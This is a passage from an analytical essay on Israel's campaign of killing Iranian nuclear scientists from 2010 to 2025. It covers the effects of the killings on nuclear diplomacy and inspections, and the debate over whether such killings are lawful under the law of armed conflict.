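The pause in the killings is well established. After Ahmadi Roshan's death in January 2012, no Iranian nuclear scientist is known to have been killed until November 2020, although Iran claimed to have foiled an attempt in 2015. The standard account is that Israel ended the campaign in 2013 because the United States, which was trying to negotiate with Iran, pressed it to stop. Both that date and that reason are much less certain than the pause.

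The claim of American pressure goes back to *U.S. pushing Israel to stop assassinating Iranian nuclear scientists*, a CBS News article by Dan Raviv from March 2014. People close to the Israeli intelligence agencies told Raviv that the Obama administration had pressed them, with "more than a hint", to stop the assassinations. He gave no date for the halt. He also reported a second motive, which was that Mossad officials had decided the campaign was too dangerous and did not want their best agents caught and hanged. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had told the Mossad to look instead for evidence that Iran was cheating on the interim accord.

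Two years earlier, in March 2012, TIME had published a different explanation from senior Israeli officials, who said that the Mossad had cut its operations in Iran, including assassinations, by "dozens of percent" in recent months. They attributed the cut to Netanyahu's fear of another failure like that of 1997, when Jordan caught two Mossad agents who had poisoned a Hamas leader, and Netanyahu had to send the antidote and free the movement's founder from prison. The Mossad was also running short of new targets. Solar Daily contrasted this report with a remark by Israel's military chief, Benny Gantz, that he was "escalating all those special operations". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Gantz commanded the armed forces rather than the Mossad and was talking about operations all over the world.

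Bergman and Fassihi give a third version, in which Israel suspended its sabotage and assassinations in 2012, when talks between Washington and Tehran began. This is possible, because the two governments were already exchanging messages that year and Israel knew about it. But the direct and permanent channel opened only in March 2013, fourteen months after the last killing.

American pressure is therefore a better explanation of why Israel did not resume the killings than of why it stopped them. If Israel made a formal decision in 2013, that decision extended a pause that had already lasted a year. The sources may also have been biased, since Mossad officers unhappy with Netanyahu's caution in 2012 had a motive to call him timid, and Israelis who disliked Obama's diplomacy in 2014 had a motive to complain of American interference. All of the explanations could be partly true.

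Even the weaker version is hard to reconcile with the claim that killing scientists reveals an aim of permanent denial. Israel stopped while Iran still had plenty of living specialists and a growing stock of enriched uranium. A state set on denial whatever the consequences would have continued, unless it lacked the means. A pause due to risk or American pressure is little evidence of what Israel wanted, but it shows that Israel could be held back, and that may be all Iran needed to know. Raviv's report appeared four months after the interim accord, and none of these accounts mentions an American promise to Tehran about the killings. Still, Iranian negotiators could see for themselves in 2013 that nobody had killed a nuclear scientist for well over a year.

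### From Oman to the 2015 deal

Iran had refused direct talks before the killings began. In 2009 Obama sent two letters to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Khamenei answered the first but not the second, which proposed direct negotiations on the nuclear programme. *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study based partly on interviews with former American and Israeli officials, describes the secret contacts that followed. Oman tried to set up a line between the two governments, and Senator John Kerry used it to send messages to Tehran in 2011 and the first half of 2012. Israel discovered the contacts and leaked them to the Israeli press in April 2012. A permanent channel opened in March 2013, and in June Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on better relations with the West. Under the interim accord of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and diluted or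 converted all its uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, according to Iran Watch.

Khamenei thus ignored an offer of direct talks before any of these four men had been killed, and his government accepted one after all four were dead. Much else happened in between, so the change cannot be credited to the killings. The Security Council passed its toughest sanctions yet in June 2010, a European oil embargo followed, and Iran's oil shipments fell by more than half. The Lowy Institute wrote that what brought Iran to the table was "essentially sanctions, but also sabotage".

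Israel influenced the outcome mainly by threatening war. In 2011 and 2012 Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, led Washington to believe they might soon bomb Iran. *Restraining an Ally* attributes the harshest American sanctions partly to that pressure. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, told Sanger that before the negotiations the United States was closer to war with Iran than at any time since 1979.

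The case that the killings helped bring about the deal rests on the wider covert campaign. Sanger reported that many of Obama's aides believed sabotage had played a critical role, partly because it convinced Iran's elite that foreign agents had infiltrated the programme. But they meant a long-running American effort against equipment, and Sanger thought it might be years before anyone knew how much such tactics had mattered. The killings may have added to the fear of infiltration, since the attackers knew where their victims lived and when they drove to work. No Iranian decision-maker is on record as saying this was a reason to negotiate.

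Maher (2012), in *The Covert War against Iran's Nuclear Program*, argued that covert action would make a later compromise harder by deepening suspicion between Washington and Tehran. Another critic at the time, the former State Department specialist Mark Fitzpatrick, told TIME that the assassinations undercut the international consensus on sanctions. The consensus held and Iran still agreed to a deal, so these effects, if real, were too small to prevent it. Maher could still be partly right, since the deal might have come sooner or gone further if the scientists had lived.

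The killings are more likely to have harmed inspections, where Tobey expected trouble. Between January 2012 and May 2013 the IAEA and Iran held ten rounds of talks on the agency's unanswered questions and on issues such as access to Iranian personnel, without concrete results. But Iran had been keeping inspectors away from Mohsen Fakhrizadeh since at least 2006, so the killings may only have given it a better excuse for denying access.

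The killings probably made little difference to the 2015 deal. Sanctions and the fear of war gave both sides stronger reasons to negotiate, and no further killings took place during the talks. Nobody knows how Iran would have reacted to one in, say, the spring of 2015.

Israel was not a party to the deal and had promised Iran nothing. A few weeks after the deal, the Israeli defence minister, Moshe Ya'alon, told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that he bore no responsibility "for the life expectancy of Iranian scientists". The Jerusalem Post's *Israel behind assassinations of Iran nuclear scientists, Ya'alon hints* (2015) reported this as a hint that Israel was behind the earlier killings. Ya'alon added that Israel would prefer to stop Iran's military programme through sanctions. The safety of Iranian physicists who had worked on that programme depended largely on whether Washington was willing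 to restrain Israel.

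## The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020

Israel resumed killing Iranian nuclear scientists after President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal in May 2018. The first was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of the Amad Plan. Israeli intelligence had watched him since 2007 and had called off an attempt to kill him in 2009. Bergman and Fassihi report that the effort started again after the American withdrawal. Israel killed him in November 2020, a few weeks after Americans elected Joe Biden, who wanted to rejoin the deal.

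The killing mainly sped up a bill that was already before Iran's parliament. Within five days the bill, which ordered a large expansion of enrichment, had become law. Within five months Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and talks to restore the nuclear deal eventually failed. Most of this had other causes, so it does not prove that killing a scientist ends bargaining.

### Fakhrizadeh's career

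Fakhrizadeh was born in Qom in 1961 and joined the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's clerical government, after the 1979 revolution. He trained as a nuclear physicist, taught at a university closely linked to the Guards, and rose to brigadier general. The CIA concluded in 2007 that his academic post was a cover story. As a key figure in a military body called the Physics Research Center, he had planned and bought parts for Iran's first enrichment plant. He then ran the Amad Plan until Iran halted it in 2003. In 2011 he founded the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian initials SPND, which Western governments saw as the Amad Plan's successor. He was also a deputy defence minister when he died.

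These were an organiser's jobs. He had more in common with General Groves, who managed the American bomb project, than with Oppenheimer, to whom The New York Times once compared him. A manager like that may know less physics than his staff, but he knows which of them can solve which problem, what the old project left unfinished and how to get parts and money. Iranian officials said after his death that he had also led the team behind the country's first Covid-19 test kits. They had an interest in praising him, but if the claim is true, it is another example of him running a team.

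Whether he was still working on a bomb is disputed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*, a 2020 American government report stated that he led military research on "weaponization-relevant dual-use technical activities", meaning work with both nuclear and other uses. The report also concluded that Iran was not then carrying out the key activities needed to design and develop a weapon. Israel maintained that parts of the Amad Plan had continued under his supervision. In a 2018 speech about Iran's nuclear archive, Netanyahu told his audience to remember Fakhrizadeh's name.

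### The attack and its timing

On 27 November 2020 attackers shot Fakhrizadeh on a road outside Tehran while he was travelling with his wife and bodyguards. He died the same day. Israel did not claim the killing, but unnamed American officials confirmed Israeli involvement to The New York Times, and Yossi Cohen, who led the Mossad when Fakhrizadeh was killed, came close to admitting it on television in June 2021.

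Biden was due to take office on 20 January. He had written in September that the United States would rejoin the nuclear deal if Iran returned to strict compliance, and Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, had said that Iran would comply fully if the United States did. Israel's ambassador in Washington said publicly on 16 November that rejoining would be a mistake.

Iran had begun to reduce its compliance with the deal in May 2019, a year after the American withdrawal, and by 5 January 2020 it no longer observed any of the key operational limits, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. By November 2020 it held 2,443 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, about twelve times what the deal allowed. But it was still enriching only to about 4.5 percent, its production had slowed over the previous quarter, and inspectors had seen no change in its cooperation. The Arms Control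 Association took this as a sign that Iran was avoiding anything that might make it harder for the United States to return to the deal.

### The law of December 2020

Iranian legislators had drafted a bill in response to American sanctions before Fakhrizadeh was shot. Republic World (2020) dates the bill to August. Iran International's *Government, Parliament Dispute Way Forward Over Nuclear Program* says members first introduced it in early November, around the anniversary of the 1979 seizure of the American embassy. According to IranWire, parliament voted to treat it as urgent on 3 November, the day of the American election.

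The bill's most important provisions predated the killing. Nuclear Engineering International's *Iranian Parliament Approves Bill Specifying Increased Uranium Enrichment* (2020), published on 5 November, lists an annual output of at least 120 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent and at least 1,000 more advanced centrifuges at Natanz. World Nuclear News' *Iranian parliament orders increase in uranium enrichment* reports that the government would also have to stop applying the Additional Protocol if European banking and oil purchases did not return to normal. The protocol gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to places that a country has not declared as nuclear sites.

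The killing sped up the bill's passage. In early November, parliament had given the bill a status under which members were supposed to consider it within two weeks, and that period had run out before Fakhrizadeh died. Two days after his death, members raised the status to "double urgency", which meant almost immediate debate. The motion passed by 232 votes out of 246, according to Financial Tribune's *Parliament Passes Motion for Removal of Sanctions*. On 1 December, 251 members approved the bill's outline amid chants of "Death to America", and the Guardian Council, which vets legislation, approved the law the next day.

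The final text, which NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program* gives in English, was largely the same as the November version but stricter in some respects. It required 20 percent enrichment to start immediately, where the earlier bill had allowed two months, and it made officials who refused to carry it out liable to criminal penalties. It was looser in one respect, allowing a year to install 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges that the November bill had required by March 2021.

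The bill would probably have passed without the killing, since hardliners held a solid majority. But President Rouhani's government opposed it and argued that nuclear policy belonged to the Supreme National Security Council, a body drawn from several branches of the state. At a calmer time, that dispute might have delayed the bill for some time. Rouhani warned parliament not to "take the bait" by overreacting to the killing, according to Iran International's *Iran Parliament Passes Bill To Escalate Nuclear Standoff*, but members ignored him. Some blamed the 2015 deal for Fakhrizadeh's death.

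The law's timing mattered because it gave the other parties to the deal two months to restore Iran's oil and banking business before Iran cut inspections. Since the law took effect on 25 December, the deadline fell in late February, about a month after Biden's inauguration. The same law passed in the spring would have given him longer to negotiate.

Iran explained the law to the IAEA in a note that the agency circulated as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). In it, Iran gives the American withdrawal and the return of sanctions as the root cause, and says that Fakhrizadeh's killing and an earlier act of sabotage at Natanz later made matters worse. It also promises to reverse its steps if the other parties remove the sanctions. Iran had a motive to blame sanctions because it wanted relief from them, but the November votes support its account.

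### From 20 to 60 percent

Rouhani's government was slow to carry out the law. *Iran's Government Delays Implementation Of Law* (Esfandiari, 2020) reported at the end of December that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the atomic energy organisation, was asking where the money would come from. On 31 December, however, Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich to 20 percent at Fordow "in order to comply with this act" (IAEA, 2021). Production began on 4 January 2021. Iran had not enriched to that level since the interim accord of 2013.

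Of Iran's nuclear steps in this period, this is the one the killing most plausibly helped cause, because it sped up the law, which then pushed a reluctant government to act. By early April Iran had made nearly 60 kilograms of the material. The law required 120 kilograms a year, about half the amount that would have to be enriched further to make one bomb.

On 23 February Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes a stopgap that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had negotiated in Tehran two days earlier. It let the agency continue its necessary monitoring for up to three months. Iran later extended the arrangement, then let it expire on 24 June. Tobey had warned of this kind of damage. But the November bill already contained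 the threat to inspections, so the killing can explain only why Iran carried out that threat so soon.

Iran's decision to enrich uranium to 60 percent had little to do with Fakhrizadeh's killing. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran announced the decision two days later, and the IAEA confirmed on 17 April that enrichment to 60 percent had started. The Arms Control Association called the decision a direct response to the sabotage.

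Even this step had roots in the sanctions dispute. Khamenei had said in February that enrichment might reach 60 percent if Washington refused to lift sanctions. In a report dated two days before the explosion, American intelligence also expected Iran to consider 60 percent if it got no relief. SIPRI's *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?* interpreted the move as a political message that Iran had gone as far as it could without making weapons-grade uranium. It also noted that Iran could easily reverse the move. Production was small at first, at about nine grams an hour, but Iran kept going and the stock eventually became large.

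### The Vienna talks

Indirect talks between Iran and the United States opened in Vienna on 6 April 2021, a little over four months after Fakhrizadeh's death and five days before the explosion at Natanz. After the explosion, Zarif said that Iran would not let sabotage affect the negotiations, and the second round began on 15 April as Iran was preparing its first 60 percent uranium. By the time the sixth round ended on 20 June, the European Union's coordinator had said that an agreement was taking shape. Iran's government is unlikely to have taken part in all six rounds if it had decided that no concession could help it.

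The killing may nevertheless have damaged the talks through the December law. On 20 July a spokesman for Rouhani's government said a committee of the Supreme National Security Council had found the Vienna draft incompatible with that law. The Iran Primer reports that a spokesman for the council denied there had been any agreement to reject. Iran International's *Rouhani Rues Missed Chance Over Iran Nuclear Deal And Lifting Sanctions* reports that Rouhani told his cabinet a deal had been possible as early as March and that the law had prevented it.

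Rouhani's claim deserves some skepticism, because he was about to leave office and had domestic opponents to blame. Iran's parliament was also not the only cause of the delay. Biden said in February that he would not lift sanctions first, Iran refused to meet the Americans directly until he did, and the two sides spent weeks arguing over the order of steps. The law probably did not constrain Khamenei either, because he had the last word on nuclear policy and the law was written as a way to meet conditions he had set. He was still defending it in July 2024, according to JURIST's *Iran supreme leader defends law stalling nuclear talks* (2024).

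The talks went on for another year under Rouhani's successor, Ebrahim Raisi, whose negotiators withdrew many of the compromises made in the spring. The talks stalled in March 2022, mainly because Iran wanted the United States to take the Revolutionary Guards off its list of terrorist organisations, according to The Iran Primer's *After Long Delay, U.S.-Iran Talks in Qatar Falter*. The European Union presented what it called a final text that August. In September Iran said it still wanted a guarantee that no future American government would leave the deal, lasting relief from sanctions, a way to verify that the other side was keeping the terms, and an end to an IAEA investigation of old uranium traces. In November Biden told a woman at a campaign rally that the deal was "dead".

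Iran most wanted an assurance that the United States would not leave the nuclear deal again, as it had in 2018 while Iran was complying. Iran's demands did not include protection for its scientists. The commitment problem raised by the 2018 withdrawal would have existed even if Fakhrizadeh had lived.

### Was the target the man or the talks?

Four days after the killing, Perkovich (2020) argued in *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?* that the aim was less to prevent an Iranian bomb than to stop Iran from negotiating with Biden. To think it was mainly about the bomb, he wrote, one has to believe that Iran had decided to build one and that losing a single official would change Khamenei's mind or significantly slow the work. He doubted both. In his view, the leaders who approved the killing preferred conflict that might bring down the Iranian government to a nuclear deal that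 would leave it in place.

That would be an unlimited aim, yet Perkovich still hoped that Iran's leaders would resist playing into the assassins' hands and would explore with Biden how to revive the deal. This advice makes sense if he was right about the motive. An attacker who kills to prevent an agreement must think that one is possible, and a government that abandons the talks in response gives the attacker what it wanted. Rouhani's warning about the bait rested on the same reasoning. But this reasoning assumes that the other side in the talks is reliable, and after 2018 Iran had good reason to doubt that the United States was.

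The rival explanation is that Israel had the limited aim of removing one man it considered indispensable. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said after the killing that Iran would find nobody with the special skills to replace Fakhrizadeh at his level. Perkovich's first condition is also too strict, because Israel could have wanted to weaken a bomb project that Iran might start later. Fakhrizadeh would have been an obvious choice to lead it because he had run the previous one.

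Other writers doubted that he was indispensable. Responsible Statecraft's *Iran's nuclear advances went on, even as its scientists were picked off* argued that Iran's expertise had become home-grown and that many people were ready to replace a leader who was killed. Tobey thought the American army could very likely have replaced even Groves. He added that an attacker gains little by killing people for past contributions, because it has to predict whose skills a programme will need next. Khamenei ordered officials to continue Fakhrizadeh's work in every field. Israel evidently did not regard SPND as finished, since more of SPND's people died in later attacks.

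The timing does not settle the matter. Bergman and Fassihi date the preparations to late 2019 or early 2020, long before the American election, which suggests that Israel wanted Fakhrizadeh dead whoever won. But they also report that Israel was encouraged to act by Trump's growing chance of defeat and by Iran's mild response when the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. Israel faced the prospect that Biden would restore the nuclear deal, and that his government might object to assassinations, as Obama's had. Either was a reason to act before Biden took office in January 2021, and Israel may well have had both in mind.

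Fakhrizadeh's case also bears on whether attackers kill scientists for what they know. He probably knew as much about Iran's past weapons work as anyone alive, including during the years when the United States kept to the nuclear deal. Yet according to Bergman and Fassihi, the effort to kill him resumed only after the United States left the deal. This suggests that the deal, or the American restraint that came with it, had given him some protection, although he was also heavily guarded and hard to reach. Iran could have made other concessions that concerned him directly, but it refused the IAEA's requests to interview him and kept SPND open, so nobody can say whether either concession would have saved his life.

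## The killings of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel killed nine Iranian nuclear scientists in a single night, more than twice as many as died in the campaign of 2010 to 2012. To Vima's *Inside 'Operation Narnia,' the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn't Pull Off* reports that Israeli officials had concluded that sabotage and occasional assassinations were not enough, and that they would eventually have to destroy the nuclear programme and kill its leading experts from the air. Israel therefore seems to have wanted to stop the programme permanently rather than delay it. Yet during the same war it warned other Iranian scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, a threat that makes sense only if scientists who stay away from weapons can expect to live.

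### From 100 names to about a dozen

Most of the public detail about the operation comes from a joint investigation by The Washington Post and the American television programme Frontline, with help from Bellingcat's open-source investigators. In Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2025), an anonymous Israeli commander who helped plan the killings describes mapping roughly 100 scientists and then choosing "the most valuable targets". About a dozen were chosen, according to i24NEWS's *How Israel and U.S. combined secret strikes and diplomacy on Iran*. The planners called the plan Operation Narnia, after C. S. Lewis's fantasy world, because even they found it fantastical.

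The strikes hit homes across Tehran in the early hours. People familiar with the attacks told the journalists Norman and Lieber that Israel killed all nine men almost simultaneously so that none could go into hiding. Accounts differ on the death of Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived the 2010 bombing. Frontline reports that he died in a separate strike, less than two hours after the one that killed Tehranchi, while the Institute for Science and International Security says both men were in the same building.

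Tehranchi lived in a block of flats known as the Professors' Complex. Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist whose family lived three floors below, told Frontline that the strike destroyed everything from the third floor to the ninth. His daughter, son-in-law and grandson died. The family knew Tehranchi as a physicist who ran a university, but did not know he was important to the government. The investigators estimated from the damage that the weapon or weapons had the force of a roughly 500-pound bomb.

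L'Orient Today's *'Unprecedented operation'* reports that the Post and Bellingcat verified 71 civilian deaths in five of the strikes on scientists, an average of 14 per strike. One strike killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Iranian human rights news agency HRANA counted 1,190 soldiers and civilians killed in the whole war, so the 71 verified deaths are about 6 percent of the total.

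Israel left most of the people on its original list alive. The commander also spoke of eliminating "all major nuclear scientists in Iran", so they may have survived because they mattered less to the programme, whether or not they had worked on weapons.

The choice of targets partly supports the idea that Israel killed people for what they knew. The Institute found that the eleven scientists Israel eventually named were 60 years old on average and that at least nine had worked on the Amad Plan, which ended more than twenty years earlier. But all eleven worked or had worked for SPND, the military research body that Fakhrizadeh founded, and six had been senior managers there. Abbasi had recently said on Iranian television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. Israel could have killed him for what he knew, what he was doing or what he had offered to do.

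### The two strikes on Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber

Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, aged 50, headed an SPND group that works on explosives. The United States sanctioned him in May 2025. On 13 June an Israeli strike on his home in Tehran killed his 17-year-old son, Hamid Reza. Sedighi Saber survived and moved to his father-in-law's house in Astaneh Ashrafiyeh, a town in the northern province of Gilan.

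Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, has reconstructed what happened next. Relatives travelled to the house to mourn Hamid Reza. At about 1:15 in the morning on 24 June, hours before the ceasefire, a strike destroyed four homes there and injured 33 people. Local authorities named fifteen dead, including Sedighi Saber, his two daughters (one a 22-year-old medical student) and a 14-year-old boy who had come with his family to offer condolences. An uncle of Hamid Reza who had come for the memorial service died with his wife and young son.

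Sedighi Saber was mourning his son at his father-in-law's house at the time of the second strike, and is very unlikely to have been building a weapon there. The strike therefore fits the view that Israel killed scientists for their knowledge better than the view that it wanted to interrupt their current work. But he still headed a military research group and could have returned to it after the war, so the second view remains possible. No report suggests that he had offered to give up that work. The timing is evidence against one version of the unlimited reading, in which Israel expected to go on killing scientists for as long as it liked. An attacker with that expectation would have little reason to hurry before a ceasefire, so Israel may have believed that the ceasefire would restrict it.

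### Why the counts differ

Reports of the number of scientists killed range from nine to more than 30. The lowest number comes from the IDF statement of 14 June, which covers only the opening strikes. The IDF's later list of eleven adds Sedighi Saber and Asghar Hashemitabar, an expert in measuring detonations.

On 23 June, the day before Sedighi Saber died, Joshua Zarka, the Israeli ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that Israel had killed at least 14 scientists. Arab News carried the interview. Jordan and Whitlark give the same minimum in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*.

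In July, the Institute for Science and International Security counted 19 scientists killed, adding eight names from Iranian media to Israel's eleven. It found no evidence linking any of the eight to SPND or the Amad Plan. One of them, Tahereh Taheri, was a chemical engineer killed in a strike apparently aimed at her husband, Hashemitabar. Another was an AI specialist who may have died only because a building across from his home exploded. A third, Ali Bekai Karimi, has almost the same name as Ali Bakouei Ketrimi on the Israeli list, so the Institute may have counted one man twice.

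Ynet's *'Dead men walking'* relays the highest figure, more than 30, from the British newspaper The Telegraph. The counts differ partly because sources disagree about who is a nuclear scientist, and partly because they disagree about whether to count only intended victims. The eleven are the most useful group for judging Israel's aims, because Israel named them and gave reasons for killing them, but they are not all the scientists who died.

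### Israel claims the killings

Before 2025, attackers in Iran had struck at most two scientists in one day, in November 2010. Israel had also kept its assassinations separate from open war. In June 2025 it killed scientists, commanders and their neighbours in the same hours that it bombed nuclear plants, and it destroyed a copy of the archive of Iran's old weapons research. An attacker that targets both documents and the people who can work without them appears to be trying to remove the knowledge itself.

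Israel also admitted the killings openly, which was new. The IDF published names within a day, and Israel wrote in a letter to the UN Security Council that the operation targeted military facilities, parts of the weapons programme and "key individuals" in Iran's effort to get a nuclear weapon. The admission ended the deniability that had made it easier to negotiate after earlier killings, and it meant that Israel had to explain itself.

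The explanations do not agree. Zarka told the Associated Press that the scientists died "not because of the fact that they knew physics" but because they were personally involved in producing a nuclear weapon. On this account, a physicist who did other work would not have been killed. In the same interview, however, Zarka said that the dead "basically had everything in their mind", and gave both their know-how and their continuing work as reasons for killing them. The commander who spoke to Frontline emphasised what the men knew, calling knowledge "the core asset of any weaponization program".

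The scientists' weapons work and their knowledge may both have been part of one motive. If a planner considered only people working on weapons, he would naturally start with those who knew the most, and anyone who left that work would no longer be a target. But a planner could also have chosen people for their knowledge and treated their current jobs as a detail. Israel's statements fit both methods, and only its treatment of an expert known to have left weapons work could show which one it used.

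### The talks, the offer of 15 June and the inspectors

Israel attacked while Iran and the United States were negotiating, days before their next scheduled meeting. Outlook India's *Israeli Military Warns Iranians To Evacuate Arms Factories In Farsi Tongue* reported that the talks were off by 15 June. The Post found that Israel and the United States had prepared the surprise together. Ynet's *Operation Narnia* summarises the Post's account, in which the two governments faked a rift while Israel made its final preparations.

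This affects whether Iran can bargain with Washington if Israel cannot be appeased. Before the 2015 deal, Washington had seemed able to hold Israel back, but in 2025 the appearance that it was doing so was part of the deception. The next time an American president appears to quarrel with Israel over Iran, Tehran will have reason to wonder whether the quarrel is real.

On 15 June, the third day of the bombing, the United States made Iran what Ynet calls President Trump's final offer, and Iran rejected it. About a week later American aircraft and missiles struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The offer is evidence that concessions could have satisfied at least one of Iran's enemies, because it set terms on which Washington would stop. But the offer was American, and Netanyahu had by then called on Iranians to rise up against Khamenei's government. That call is much more direct evidence of an unlimited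 aim than the death of any physicist.

Iran's leaders may have refused because they thought the terms demanded too much, or because they expected Israel to keep attacking whatever they signed. Pauly distinguishes these two reasons for defiance, but the refusal alone cannot show which one applied. No one can isolate the effect of the scientists' deaths either, because over the same two days Iran had also lost much of its senior military command and come under heavy air attack, which would have made it difficult for any government to accept an enemy's terms.

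After the war Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Tobey had feared that killings would lead governments to hide their specialists, and the case of Hashemitabar shows why Iran might do so. In 2011, according to an Associated Press report that the Institute cites, Iran identified him to the agency as someone in the nuclear programme whom the agency's experts could not question. Israel killed him in June 2025. No evidence links his killing to the agency's knowledge of his name, and Israel had its own sources, including the archive it stole from Tehran in 2018.

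Iran had other grievances against the agency. On 12 June, the day before the attack, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations. The bombing of sites that inspectors had been visiting would probably have led Iran to break with the agency even if no scientists had been killed. The suspension still made any future bargain harder, because Iran would need inspections to prove that it was keeping its side.

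### The warnings to other scientists

The best evidence that Israel's aim was limited is the warning it gave to scientists it had not killed. The Institute reports that during the war Israel used social media to reach a much larger group of scientists and warned them explicitly that they would be killed if they worked on nuclear weapons. Israel also offered rewards and safety to Iranians who informed on secret nuclear activities.

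This is a conditional threat of the kind Schelling described, with an implied promise of safety for those who comply. An attacker that meant to kill every capable physicist in Iran would be foolish to send a warning that gave its targets time to hide. Iran's government also says it already meets the condition. Ali Larijani, then one of the country's most powerful officials, told Frontline after the war that it was not the policy of the Islamic Republic to pursue nuclear weapons. If he was telling the truth, Iranian scientists could comply without giving anything up.

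The implied promise is hard to believe, partly because of Iran's own planning. When its leaders wound down the Amad Plan in 2003, they decided to divide the work into covert activities and overt ones that could pass as ordinary research. In memoranda that the Institute quotes from the stolen archive, Tehranchi tells colleagues that the total number of staff will not fall, and another physicist, Majid Shahriari, says that overt work should be explicable "as part of something else". Ten of the eleven scientists on the Israeli list held university posts. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, described the dead to Frontline as university lecturers who worked in labs and classrooms, which may well be accurate, though incomplete.

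A scientist who has really moved to civilian research therefore looks much like one using it as cover. It is hard for him to prove his innocence to Israel, or for Israel to promise that it will recognise it. The threat is also vaguer in practice than its wording suggests. The Institute understands it to cover secret work on centrifuges as well as weapons, and an engineer asked to make a component may not know where it will be used.

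Many of the surviving scientists do not seem to have relied on the promise. A senior Iranian official told The Telegraph that Iran had moved most of them and their families to safe houses in Tehran or villas on the northern coast, and had replaced those who had been teaching with people unconnected to the nuclear programme. These moves do not prove that the threat failed. Officials may have hidden scientists who wanted to quit, and scientists who intended to carry on would have had the most reason to hide. But the moves suggest that neither the state nor the scientists expected an ordinary academic life to keep the scientists safe.

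The warnings also do not show what Israel wanted from Iran as a state. As with the German engineers in Egypt, each scientist could comply alone while his government got nothing in return, so threats can be a way to achieve permanent denial with fewer deaths. The warnings show only that Israel, at least on paper, distinguished between knowing physics and using it for a weapon.

### When a scientist is a lawful target

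International law draws a similar distinction. In an armed conflict, a state may attack members of the enemy's armed forces at almost any time, including those who do research. It may attack civilians only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Israel and Iran never joined the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules, but most lawyers regard the rules as customary law, which binds every state.

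The treaty does not define direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, held expert meetings on the question and published its own guidance in 2009. Under that guidance an act must meet three tests:

1. It must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or things.
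2. It must cause that harm directly.
3. The person must carry it out to support one side and hurt the other.

Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer who took part in the meetings, applies these tests to weapons scientists in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He thinks the first is easy to meet, because merely possessing a nuclear weapon restricts what an enemy dares to do. A scientist meets the third by knowingly working on a bomb, but not by doing research that turns out to be useful for one.

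Most of the disagreement is over the second test. The ICRC holds that an act must bring about the harm in one causal step, and its guidance expressly excludes scientific research and weapons design unless they are an integral part of a specific military operation. A munitions worker is therefore a civilian whom the enemy may not attack on the way to work. Schmitt would ask instead how critical the person's contribution is. He cites a footnote about some experts who doubted that the usual protection could hold in extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. His late colleague Hays Parks went further, arguing that scientists in vital weapons programmes were civilians "in name and garb only".

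Schmitt leans towards thinking the June killings were lawful, but says he lacks the facts. He would want to know how advanced the programme was, what each man was doing and how much that work mattered.

Marten Zwanenburg, a Dutch professor of military law, takes the opposite view in the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025). He reads the record of the same expert meetings as showing that most participants thought nuclear scientists kept their protection. He also doubts that any single scientist today matters as much as Oppenheimer did. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025), Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann call the deliberate killing of civilian scientists a war crime and describe the American view, which is closer to Parks's, as a minority position.

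Israel's foreign ministry defended the killings on two grounds in an August 2025 paper, reprinted in the legal magazine JUSTICE (2026). It said that some of the dead were military scientists serving in Iran's armed forces, and that others worked for SPND on developing and assembling nuclear weapons and were "actively employing this knowledge" for use against Israel. Zwanenburg, Dumont and Budelmann all wrote before the paper appeared, and had seen no evidence that the scientists belonged to the armed forces. Military rank could change the legal answer for individuals. Fakhrizadeh was a brigadier general, and according to one report cited by the Institute, Sedighi Saber was a senior officer in the Revolutionary Guards. Airwars lists Sedighi Saber's civilian status as "contested".

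For the scientists who were civilians, the legality of the killings depends largely on whether Iran was building a weapon, which Israel and the United States had disagreed about. If American intelligence was right that it was not, a physicist's work was many steps removed from any harm to Israel, and even Schmitt's looser test is difficult to meet.

Bombing the scientists at home raises a separate legal problem. Even when a target is lawful, an attacker must take feasible precautions and must not attack if it expects civilian deaths that would be excessive compared with the military advantage it anticipates. Israel says it complied, and the commander told Frontline that his side did everything possible to limit the harm. The legal test is what the attacker expected, so a count of 71 dead civilians cannot settle the question alone. But anyone who bombs a professor's flat at night must expect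 his family and neighbours to be there. The military advantage is also less certain than it would be for a missile launcher, because it depends on how much one man's death would slow a weapon that did not yet exist. The strike on Sedighi Saber is particularly hard to defend on these terms, because it killed fourteen other people hours before a ceasefire.

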